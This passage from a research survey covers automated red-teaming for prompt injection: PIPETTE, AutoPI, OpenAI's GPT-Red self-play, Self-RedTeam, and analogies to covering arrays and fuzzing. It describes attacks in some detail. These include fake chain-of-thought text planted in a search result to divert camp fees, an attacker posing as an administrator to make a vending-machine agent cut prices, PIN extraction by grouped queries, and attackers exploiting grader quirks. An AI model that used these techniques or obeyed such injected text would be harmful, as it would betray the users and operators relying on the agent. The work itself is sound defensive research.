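| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

PIPETTE's collections were the largest and trained the strongest defence in all four settings, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But PIPETTE's generator broke more tasks as well as using more techniques, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from variety without comparing collections of equal size. When Kang and colleagues made such a comparison for jailbreaks, choosing varied examples raised the refusal rate by less than two percentage points compared with choosing them at random.

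He and colleagues had also tried adding a similar reward to RL-Hammer. They trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase and tested it with ChatInject. From the first phase's defender to the last, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trend favours the reward, but the two final defenders were only five points apart, and the generator without the reward had produced a defender as good as the better of them in its first phase.

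### Keeping the agent useful

A better collection of attacks was not enough to preserve the agents' ordinary abilities. After standard reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 58 of the 97 tasks without an attack, down from 60, and Llama completed 34, down from 39. One likely reason is that an agent gets zero reward both for giving up on the user's task and for obeying the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two mistakes.

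PIPETTE's own training method deals with this in two steps. Before acting, the agent has to write down whether the material it has just read tries to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A second reward then judges individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection, and can ask how likely the model would be to write each token $y$ under two different instructions:

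$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{told to obey it})}$$

A token that begins an unwanted bank transfer is much more likely when the model is told to obey, so it gets a negative value, while a token that continues the user's task gets a positive one. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks and Llama completed 40, both slightly more than before any training.

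Two larger models trained this way held up well against the adaptive attacks. Training cut the genetic search's hijack rate on the 40 tasks from 70% to 5% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B. But the trained Qwen3.6-27B completed fewer of the users' tasks under this attack, 90% instead of 97.5%.

However, these searches were fairly weak. They used a model with only 4 billion parameters to write the attacks. The same genetic search succeeded on 12.5% of tasks against a Llama model with the MetaSecAlign defence, which Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The two studies used different tasks and attack settings, and the search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks even against the undefended Llama. Still, a better-equipped attacker would probably succeed considerably more than 10% of the time. PIPETTE also makes only one pass, with all its training attacks aimed at the undefended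 model. In KataGo's case, the attacks that mattered most came from adversaries trained against the defended program.

### A learned dictionary or a fixed catalogue

PIPETTE learns its list of techniques from its own attacks. The alternative is to write the list first and then look for an attack to fit each entry. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for generating jailbreaks that *AutoPI* cites as a precedent, is an early example. It arranges attacks in a grid, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and tries to fill every cell. Ten categories and ten styles would make 100 cells, and rewording the attack in one cell would not fill another.

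*AutoPI* does this for prompt injection with the catalogue from *SoK*, which has six classes divided into 34 techniques and, in the version used, 132 sub-techniques. For each task, it tries one ready-made attack, then writes an injection for every sub-technique, then up to three variants of each injection that failed. It stops at the first success and makes at most $1+132\times4=529$ attempts per task.

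Against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo, *AutoPI* found successful attacks using 31 of the 34 techniques but broke only 42.9% of the tasks. A rival generator trained by reinforcement learning broke 84.1% but used only 21 techniques, even with extra attempts, and more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. When *AutoPI* spent its 529 attempts rewriting the ready-made attack instead of working through the catalogue, it also broke more tasks (67%) with fewer techniques (20).

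*AutoPI*'s lead in coverage shrinks when every generator is compared on the same number of successes. With 98 successes each, *AutoPI* averages 22.9 techniques and the best rival averages 20.4. *AutoPI* has no lead on diversity measures that ignore the catalogue, where it ties with that rival under one embedding method and falls behind under another.

The main advantage of a catalogue is that it includes techniques a generator has not used, which a learned dictionary can't reveal. If a generator uses only three techniques, a dictionary built from its attacks may explain all of them perfectly, and the score would not show that thirty other techniques exist. He and colleagues could detect the plateau only because they added ChatInject attacks from outside. Dictionaries learned from different collections also contain different primitives, so they don't provide a common scale for comparing generators.

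The same external standard can expose gaps in existing collections. *SoK* gathers 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets. Yet according to *AutoPI*, the benchmarks researchers usually use to test agent defences cover only two to four of the six classes, while people attacking a live defence used some of the neglected classes much more heavily.

A dictionary like PIPETTE's, on the other hand, can take in a new technique as soon as it works, while a catalogue lacks it until somebody adds it. A catalogue also contains little about combinations. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs, 374,660 sets of three and more than six billion sets of six, and *AutoPI* deliberately tries only one at a time. The typical hand-written attack in the public datasets combines three techniques. The catalogue also leaves out how an injection reaches the agent, such as through an e-mail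 or a web page, so two attacks that differ only in their route count as the same.

A tester can also try a technique without searching it thoroughly. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use a single technique, inserting fake turns of conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but had not explored it fully. A factory that spreads its effort evenly over a catalogue of techniques could miss the same weakness.

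It is also unknown whether wider catalogue coverage improves defences. *AutoPI* released its attacks for use in training, but did not train a model on them.

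## GPT-Red: an attacker trained at the scale of a production model

PIPETTE and competing methods trained their generators against small, fixed models. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, learned by attacking a group of defenders that were also learning, on a budget close to that of a commercial model. It is a language model built for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. It specialises in prompt injection, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

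The attacks on PIPETTE's agents were indirect injections, planted in material that an agent reads. Wallace and colleagues also study direct injections, in which the user is the attacker and types a message meant to override the developer's instructions, for example to get a chatbot to reveal a secret PIN. GPT-5.6 resists direct injections far better than indirect ones, so anyone reporting a success rate needs to specify which form it measures.

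### One round of self-play

Each round starts with a choice of environment and defender. An environment consists of a conversation, a set of files and the tools an agent may use. In one published example, a user asks for a PDF agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and the agent starts by searching the web. The training program chooses where to place the attack, here in a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as diverting the camp's fees to another bank account.

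GPT-Red then writes a draft attack to a file and submits it through a tool, which inserts the text, runs the defender from that point and reports what the defender did. The report often includes the probability the defender assigned to each token. GPT-Red can edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. When its goal was to extract a four-digit PIN, it learned to divide the remaining possibilities into groups and query the defender to find out which group contained it.

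Once GPT-Red submits a final attack, the program discards the drafts and checks that the attack is legitimate. It may, for example, require the text to have the format of a real search result or stay within a length limit. An invalid attack gets no reward. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and the defender continues its task. In the football example, the planted text imitated the defender's private reasoning, including a false memory that the agenda had to tell parents to wire their fees to a certain account. GPT-5.1 treated this as its own reasoning and put the instruction in the document, but GPT-5.6 recognised it as an injection and ignored it.

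Finally, the program scores both sides and updates both models by reinforcement learning. GPT-Red receives a reward for achieving its goal, while the defender receives one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't score well just by abandoning the task.

During training, GPT-Red's success rate rose when it found a new technique and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Early on, it used blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it imitated private reasoning, a technique known as a fake chain of thought. The two sides could have cycled through the same strategies, as StarCraft agents can. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues ran saved versions of an attacker against saved versions of its defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which is good evidence that the attacker was improving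 and not just forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

OpenAI already had many tasks for teaching its models to browse, write code and use other software. It converted these into attack environments by interrupting the agent and letting GPT-Red edit something the agent was about to read. This could be the body of an e-mail, a calendar entry, part of a web page, a local file or the output of a function. Every new type of task OpenAI adds to its ordinary training can therefore become a new attack environment.

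The threat model is narrow. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a small set of files, but may not touch privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. Even so, the attack space is enormous. If the tool response is a 500-token search result and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible texts.

In some environments, the final attack must be an image that leaves the user's task solvable, and GPT-Red can call an image generator to make it. In one case it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. In jailbreak environments, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The program rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for something like a translation. This addresses the problem Rando and colleagues raised about prompts that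 make a model repeat a harmful sentence.

The attackers also exploited the automatic judging. In one direct-injection task, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often used ambiguities like this. A defender trained on such "failures" learns the grader's quirks. OpenAI later revised the grading to remove some of them.

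### Why one defender was not enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often kept using a narrow class of attacks, a problem known as mode collapse. Training against many defenders reduced this problem, especially when they were robust to different attacks.

Suppose one defender is vulnerable only to fake system messages and another only to fake chains of thought. An attacker that always sends fake system messages beats only the first, while one that starts by probing for the defender's weakness can beat both. If the attacker trained against only the first defender, the two strategies would earn the same reward, so training would give it no incentive to learn to use fake chains of thought.

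Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each one against the other eight. Some of these attacks failed, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents instead of relying on one attack that beat them all. In other runs, attackers trained only against frozen defenders did well against those defenders but worse against new ones, and they were more prone to mode collapse.

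This evidence shows that the attacks varied, but not how many techniques GPT-Red covered. Wallace and colleagues judged the diversity of the final model's attacks by reading them. The defenders in the final run were earlier OpenAI models, which may share weaknesses. If one technique beat all of them, training would put little pressure on GPT-Red to find others. Counting techniques, as He and colleagues did for smaller generators, would help show whether this happened.

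### A smaller experiment in self-play

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had tested self-play on a much smaller scale in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites a request as the attacker, then answers it as the defender. A second model judges the result. In each role, the model can reason privately before it writes. Half the starting requests are harmless, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

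They also give a theoretical reason to expect self-play to work. Let $r$ be the judge's score for the defender, with 0 for a plain refusal and negative scores for harmful answers. Let $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_D^*$ be the strategies of attacker and defender at a Nash equilibrium. Then for every possible prompt $y$,

$$r(y,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\; r(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the defender could always refuse and score 0. The left-hand one holds because an attacker who knew of a prompt with a lower score would switch to it. So at equilibrium the defender is safe against every prompt, including those nobody has generated.

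That would be complete coverage, but only if training reaches an equilibrium and the judge never makes a mistake. A defender that refuses every request also satisfies the inequality. In the experiments, the trained model remained vulnerable. On WildJailbreak, a fixed collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time after self-play, compared with 43.2% after training on fixed attacks. On another collection, the rate fell only from 45.2% to 39.6%. Self-play also lowered the model's compliance with harmless requests that looked like attacks, from 89.4% to 80.6%.

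Liu and colleagues found that self-play produced attacks 21.8% more diverse, by a measure based on sentence embeddings, than training against a fixed defender did. The attacker trained against a fixed defender settled into a few patterns, such as asking for disinformation campaigns whatever the original request. The greater diversity under self-play agrees with what Wallace and colleagues later found at larger scale, but Liu and colleagues tested mainly one family of models, and only with single messages.

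When the attacker and defender shared one set of parameters, the attacker sometimes refused to write attacks. OpenAI trains GPT-Red as a separate model, which also lets the company keep it private while releasing the defenders.

### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI started GPT-Red from the parameters of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. It trained GPT-Red with roughly as much compute as it had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe this as the largest documented safety training run. This compute figure excludes pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. GPT-Red inherited the results of that stage from GPT-5.5. Its share of compute therefore isn't comparable to the 5% to 26% for KataGo's adversaries, which are percentages of the defender's total training compute.

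OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

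OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios in OpenAI's copy, compared with 13% for people, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. Some of that gap comes from the chance to experiment. GPT-5.5, without any special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query the defender first. GPT-Red's training accounts for the rest of the gap.

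People can exceed the 13%. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the human participants collectively outperformed an automated search. A crowd making many attempts is a much stronger attacker than one person submitting a single entry. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not try.

GPT-Red could also attack systems it had not trained on, including an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the easy ones and kept making progress on harder ones where GPT-5.5 stalled.

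### What GPT-5.6 learned to resist

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6, which comes in three versions called Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. The table gives success rates against the finished model by type of attack. The rates for GPT-Red's indirect injections come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the rate for the older fixed attacks comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The rates for direct injections, including fake chains of thought, come from OpenAI's announcement, and those for the held-out and human attacks come from Wallace and colleagues.

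| Attack | What the percentage counts | Success against GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct injection | All queries to the defender | 0.05% (Sol) |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection | All queries to the defender | 3.77% (Sol), 3.32% (Terra), 2.94% (Luna) |
| Fake chain of thought, direct | Attacks of this one type | Below 10% (Sol); above 95% for GPT-5.1 |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains, indirect | Attempts, averaged within each test | 11% to just under 50% |
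| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Attacks in the collection | 0% |
| Older fixed attacks on search and function calls | Attacks in the collection | 9.0% (Sol) |

The held-out tests are the hardest in the table. OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they beat a defender model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding, in which an agent edits files and runs commands. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. Since it had never trained on them, it must have learned something more general than a list of known attacks. Some of the remaining failures are errors in labelling or grading, which keep any model from reaching 100%.

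A model can fail on 0.05% of attacks in one test and almost half in another partly because the tests count different things. OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's rate by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the defender, so failed attempts lower the rate. If GPT-Red averaged 100 queries per scenario, a rate of 0.05% would mean one success for every 20 scenarios, so it could have broken up to 5% of them. The 84% for GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios and involves indirect injections, so the fall from 84% to 0.05% does not measure progress.

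The drop in successful fake chain-of-thought attacks is a fairer comparison, because both models faced the same technique. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the technique, and it mostly stopped working after OpenAI trained against it. This is strong evidence that the factory can close a gap once it has found one, but it tells us little about gaps the factory has missed.

Much of the testing also relies on GPT-Red, which supplied the training data. Of six benchmarks for direct injection, five consist of attacks by GPT-Red and the sixth comes from an online game in which people attacked one another's prompts. If GPT-Red misses a type of attack, the training and most of the tests probably miss it too. The human attacks from the 2025 competition are independent of GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, but they predate GPT-5.6.

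A further test would be to continue training GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6. In the published evaluations, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6, but it had trained only against defenders up to GPT-5.5. In KataGo's case, further training like this made a beaten adversary effective again. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, so it has reason to think stronger attacks exist.

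Robustness also improved less in the areas where GPT-Red had trained less, which Wallace and colleagues list as images, multi-turn conversations and content-policy jailbreaks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as recent models on multi-turn jailbreaks, in a test it considered preliminary. Wallace and colleagues conclude that robustness "remains far from solved".

### A thousand attempts at 0.05%

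A failure rate of 0.05% means one success in 2,000 attempts, but an attacker may be able to make thousands. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.0005$, the chance of at least one success is 39% for 1,000 attempts and over 99% for 10,000. If $p$ is cut to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A program can make the extra attempts with little difficulty, though a person typing by hand would struggle to.

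Attempts are rarely independent, however. Some scenarios are harder to attack than others, so the formula overstates the chance of success for an attacker who is stuck with a scenario assigned at random. In an extreme case, one scenario in 2,000 always fails and the rest never do. The average rate is still 0.05%, but an attacker assigned a scenario at random has only a 0.05% chance of success, however many attempts they make. In general, if scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$ and the average over $m$ scenarios is $\bar p$, then

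$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr]\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n .$$

Measurements of another model show how large the difference can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan benchmark results in which strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% with ten, close to the measured rate, but over 99% with a hundred. Some targets were evidently much harder than average to attack successfully.

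The formula can also understate the attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier queries than when it made the same number of separate attempts. An attacker can also choose the weakest scenario instead of a random one, and can reuse or share an attack that works. The 0.05% already includes GPT-Red's learning within a scenario, but not what a more persistent attacker might learn over weeks.

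Even thousands of failed attacks don't rule out a low success rate. The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge to steal a secret from an e-mail agent running Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had independently had a 0.05% chance of success, all 6,000 would still have failed about one time in twenty. Willison thinks the result suggests that the companies' training is working, but he still advises against using such an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

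### Later models and outside tests

OpenAI continued the method with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded against Astra on 0.21% of queries, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its direct injections succeeded on 0.01%. The smaller GPT-6 models improved less. 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, reports indirect robustness of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, or attack success rates of 2.87% and 4.20%. If the tests were the same, GPT-6 Luna was slightly easier to attack than GPT-5.6 Luna.

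Astra also did better on jailbreaks, including those spread over several turns. The attackers in the multi-turn test were quite different from those used in training. In another test, half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Using a separate attacker gives better evidence of generalisation than testing on more attacks from the training generator, although OpenAI still chose both attackers.

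For an outside test, Gray Swan supplied OpenAI with 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions in early 2026. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of a successful attack averaged 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. So GPT-5.6 Sol was vulnerable to some of these newer attacks, even though GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack in the 2025 collection.

Astra's improvement was also much smaller on the outside attacks than on GPT-Red's. GPT-Red's success rate on indirect injections fell by a factor of 18. Success rates in the Gray Swan test fell by a factor of about three, or three and a half if they are converted to single-attempt rates by assuming that attempts are independent. The factors are not strictly comparable, because the two tests use different scenarios and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. But if training had covered outside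 attacks as well as it covered GPT-Red's, the two improvements should have been closer in size.

The Gray Swan attacks were also set before the test, so an attacker who could study Astra and adapt to it would probably succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

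## Software testing: covering combinations and estimating what was missed

OpenAI can measure how often GPT-Red's attacks succeed, but that does not show how many kinds of attack GPT-Red never tried. Software testers have faced the same problem for decades, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone can run. Some testers choose a small set of tests that together cover every combination involving only a few settings. Others generate inputs at random and use the results to estimate what they have missed.

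### Every pair in a few dozen tests

Suppose a developer tests self-driving software in a simulator with 20 settings, such as the weather, the road surface and the speed of the car in front. If each setting has five values, there are $5^{20}$ (about $10^{14}$) scenarios. Running all of them at a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years.

But suppose the software fails whenever there is fog and the car in front brakes hard, whatever the other 18 settings are. Any scenario with both conditions reveals the fault. There are 190 ways to choose two of the 20 settings, and with five values per setting, each choice has 25 combinations, which makes 4,750 pairs of values. Each scenario contains 190 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 scenarios, and a few dozen well-chosen ones can do it. Testers call such a collection a covering array.

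To cover every combination of $t$ values, with $n$ settings that have $v$ values each, the smallest possible number of tests $N$ satisfies

$$v^t\;\le\; N\;\le\; \left\lceil v^t\,\ln\!\left[\binom{n}{t}v^t\right]\right\rceil .$$

The lower limit holds because any $t$ settings have $v^t$ combinations of values, and a test contains only one of them. For the upper limit, a random test contains any particular combination with probability $1/v^t$, so some test must contain at least that share of the combinations still missing. If the tester always adds the test that covers the most missing combinations, the number missing falls below one by the time the upper limit is reached, which means every combination has been covered.

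Lipton and Young's short lists of defenders rest on a similar argument, and the logarithm has a similar benefit here. Doubling the settings from 20 to 40 squares the number of scenarios but raises the upper limit for pairs only from 212 to 247. Larger combinations cost much more, because $t$ is in the exponent. For the simulator with 20 settings, the limits are:

| Values per combination | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Tests needed, at most |
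|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 212 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | about 1,480 |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 625 | about 9,330 |
| 6 | 606 million | 15,625 | about 316,000 |

Even 316,000 scenarios would take about five minutes to run at a thousand a second. If no failure depended on more than six settings, they would reveal every failure that 3,000 years of exhaustive testing could.

### How many factors a failure needs

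The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied real software failures between 1999 and 2004 to find out how many parameters were involved in causing them. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, most involved one or two, progressively fewer involved three or more, and all or nearly all involved between one and six. Several studies also found that testing all combinations of four to six values detected every fault that exhaustive testing did. NIST therefore calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

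Testing only pairs of values is less reliable. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which such testing would have found from 50% to 97% of faults, and describes a medical-device error that occurred only when four particular values were present together.

Rick Kuhn, who led much of this research, summarised six studies and called the evidence "certainly not conclusive". In each study, the most complicated failure involved four to six factors. Five of the six examined naturally occurring faults. These studies could count only failures that somebody had noticed and diagnosed. Faults that need ten conditions at once would seldom appear in ordinary use, so records of failures probably contain too few of them, but an adversary can look for them deliberately.

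Testers can also measure how many combinations their existing tests cover. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes estimating the remaining risk from the share of combinations the tests leave out. A hundred random scenarios in the driving simulator would contain about 98% of the pairs, 55% of the triples and 15% of the sets of four. Whether the tests look almost complete or mostly incomplete therefore depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure.

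The method is harder to apply to language models. A simulator scenario gives every setting a value, but a jailbreak that uses seven of the 397 known primitives contains only 21 of their 78,606 pairs. Covering all the pairs would therefore take more than 3,700 prompts. A language model may also refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so one run does not settle whether a combination works. As with a catalogue of techniques, the tester also has to start from a list that may be incomplete.

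### More machines, the same bugs

Fuzzing doesn't need such a list. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, runs a program on them and checks for crashes or problems such as memory leaks. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) credits Miller and colleagues with proposing the idea in 1990. Many modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. They keep inputs that reach new code and modify them further, much as an attack generator modifies attacks that have succeeded.

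Böhme and Falk (2020) asked in *Fuzzing* what a tester gains by adding machines. By then, Google had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects by fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. Böhme and Falk collected data from runs of two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 programs, totalling over four years of processor time. They counted vulnerabilities, crashes and several measures of how much code the fuzzers reached.

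They simulated extra machines by compressing time. For example, six hours of fuzzing on one machine represented 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that every machine immediately receives what the others have found, which makes the results optimistic. In a small trial, 32 fuzzers that didn't share their discoveries scaled little better than fuzzers that made no use of the program's code.

With more machines, finding the same bugs takes proportionally less time. One machine took an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of known vulnerabilities, while 512 machines took less than a minute. This follows from the proportional scaling, since 340 minutes divided by 512 is about 40 seconds.

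In fuzzing, each doubling of the number of machines found roughly the same number of additional new bugs in a fixed amount of time. If one doubling finds one more bug, finding ten more takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many machines. Across 263 programs, a straight line on a logarithmic scale explained more than 98% of the variation in the number of fuzzing runs that crashed.

Results were worse for some programs. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code than eight did in the same time. On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage unexpectedly started rising faster during a longer campaign, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have underestimated it.

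### Why rare bugs make the cost grow

Böhme and Falk explain the cost with a simple model. Let $p_i$ be the chance that one random input triggers bug $i$. After $n$ inputs, the expected number of different bugs found is

$$S(n)=\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr].$$

A bug that each input has probability $p$ of triggering typically takes about $1/p$ inputs to find. Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear once in a thousand inputs, ten that appear once in ten thousand, ten that appear once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Every tenfold increase in inputs then finds about ten more bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand bugs whose frequencies varied over many orders of magnitude, and each doubling of the inputs found about the same number of additional bugs. This pattern depends on the spread of frequencies. If all the bugs were equally rare, most would turn up at about the same time.

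The model also predicts what is left for an attacker. Suppose a defender runs $n$ inputs and fixes every bug they reveal, and an attacker then runs $n$ new inputs from the same fuzzer. The defender misses bug $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and the attacker finds it with probability $1-(1-p_i)^n$. Multiplying these and adding over all the bugs gives

$$\sum_i\bigl[(1-p_i)^n-(1-p_i)^{2n}\bigr]=S(2n)-S(n),$$

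which is exactly what the defender would have gained by doubling the budget.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google tests software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then switches to 2.5 million machines and finds five more critical ones. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so each doubling yields about 0.75 more bugs. An attacker who also used 2.5 million machines would double the total, and so would find about 0.75 of an unknown bug on average. To find five, the attacker would need about 250 million machines. Finding many new bugs is therefore very expensive, but an attacker may need only one bug.

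### Did AI bug-finders change the curve?

Practitioners who discussed the result with Böhme and Falk pointed out that a better fuzzer could reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. Language-model agents seem to have made a similar reduction in 2025 and 2026. Because they read the code and reason about it, they may fairly easily find a bug that random changes would almost never trigger.

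In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each let a user with limited access gain greater control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, according to Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (2026). Fuzzers had been testing the kernel for years, and one automated service, syzbot, reported 8,387 bugs in it from 2019 to 2023.

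Public records also show a surge in newly published vulnerabilities. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, counted 89,749 from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, reports of severe bugs at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in the latest months as in 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all, so the share found by AI could be much higher.

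These results suggest that agents can find many bugs that earlier methods missed, but they don't suggest that each new bug costs the same as the last. The $1,280 figure is an average, and the total would be the same if the first 900 bugs had cost $500 each and the last 48 almost $16,000 each. Testing whether Böhme and Falk's law still holds would require plotting new bugs against computing effort for one agent on one program.

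A smaller test found little benefit from extra effort. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave agents a larger budget to look for flaws in the rules that applications enforce, such as who may do what. Its main test had allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Of the 139 attempts that ran under the larger limits, eight succeeded, and only three of those needed more than the original allowance. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. This is consistent with each further flaw taking steeply more effort to find, but ten tasks are too few to establish how that effort grows, and these flaws differ from the crashes that fuzzers usually look for.

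Some practitioners expect the surge to end once agents have searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues found no sign of this in the code they could date. Earlier research is mixed on whether bugs run out. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found discoveries declining in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. A decline in discoveries can therefore mean that one search method is running out of bugs it can find, while another would still find many.

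Many bugs also remain unfixed after they are found. According to Lbath and colleagues, only 165 (5%) of the 3,216 bugs that Anthropic reported directly to outside maintainers had been fixed by November 2026. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is moving from searching for bugs to judging which ones matter and repairing them.

### Estimating the chance of something new

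A tester can estimate how much is still missing without knowing how many bugs or techniques exist. Suppose a factory has generated 10,000 attacks, and 50 techniques have appeared exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next attack uses a new technique at

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{50}{10{,}000}=0.5\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of techniques seen once and $n$ is the number of attacks. If many techniques have appeared only once, others have probably not appeared yet. If every technique has appeared dozens of times, a new one would be more of a surprise.

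The estimate follows from the same model as the fuzzing law. Suppose every attack uses one technique, and technique $i$ has probability $p_i$. The chance of seeing it exactly once in $n$ attacks is $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding over all techniques and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the chance that the $n$th attack uses a technique absent from the first $n-1$. With 10,000 attacks, the difference between $n-1$ and $n$ hardly matters.

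In this example, the next 1,000 attacks should reveal about five new techniques. The 0.5% is a share of attacks, so it does not give the number of missing techniques. A technique used in one of every 2,000 attacks on average would have had less than a 1% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. The missing 0.5% is therefore probably spread across at least ten or so rarer techniques, and there could be millions.

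The result also depends on how the tester sorts attacks into techniques. If a language model did the sorting and wrongly gave one attack in 200 its own label, those errors alone would produce 50 techniques seen once. Defining techniques more broadly would lower the estimate without improving the factory.

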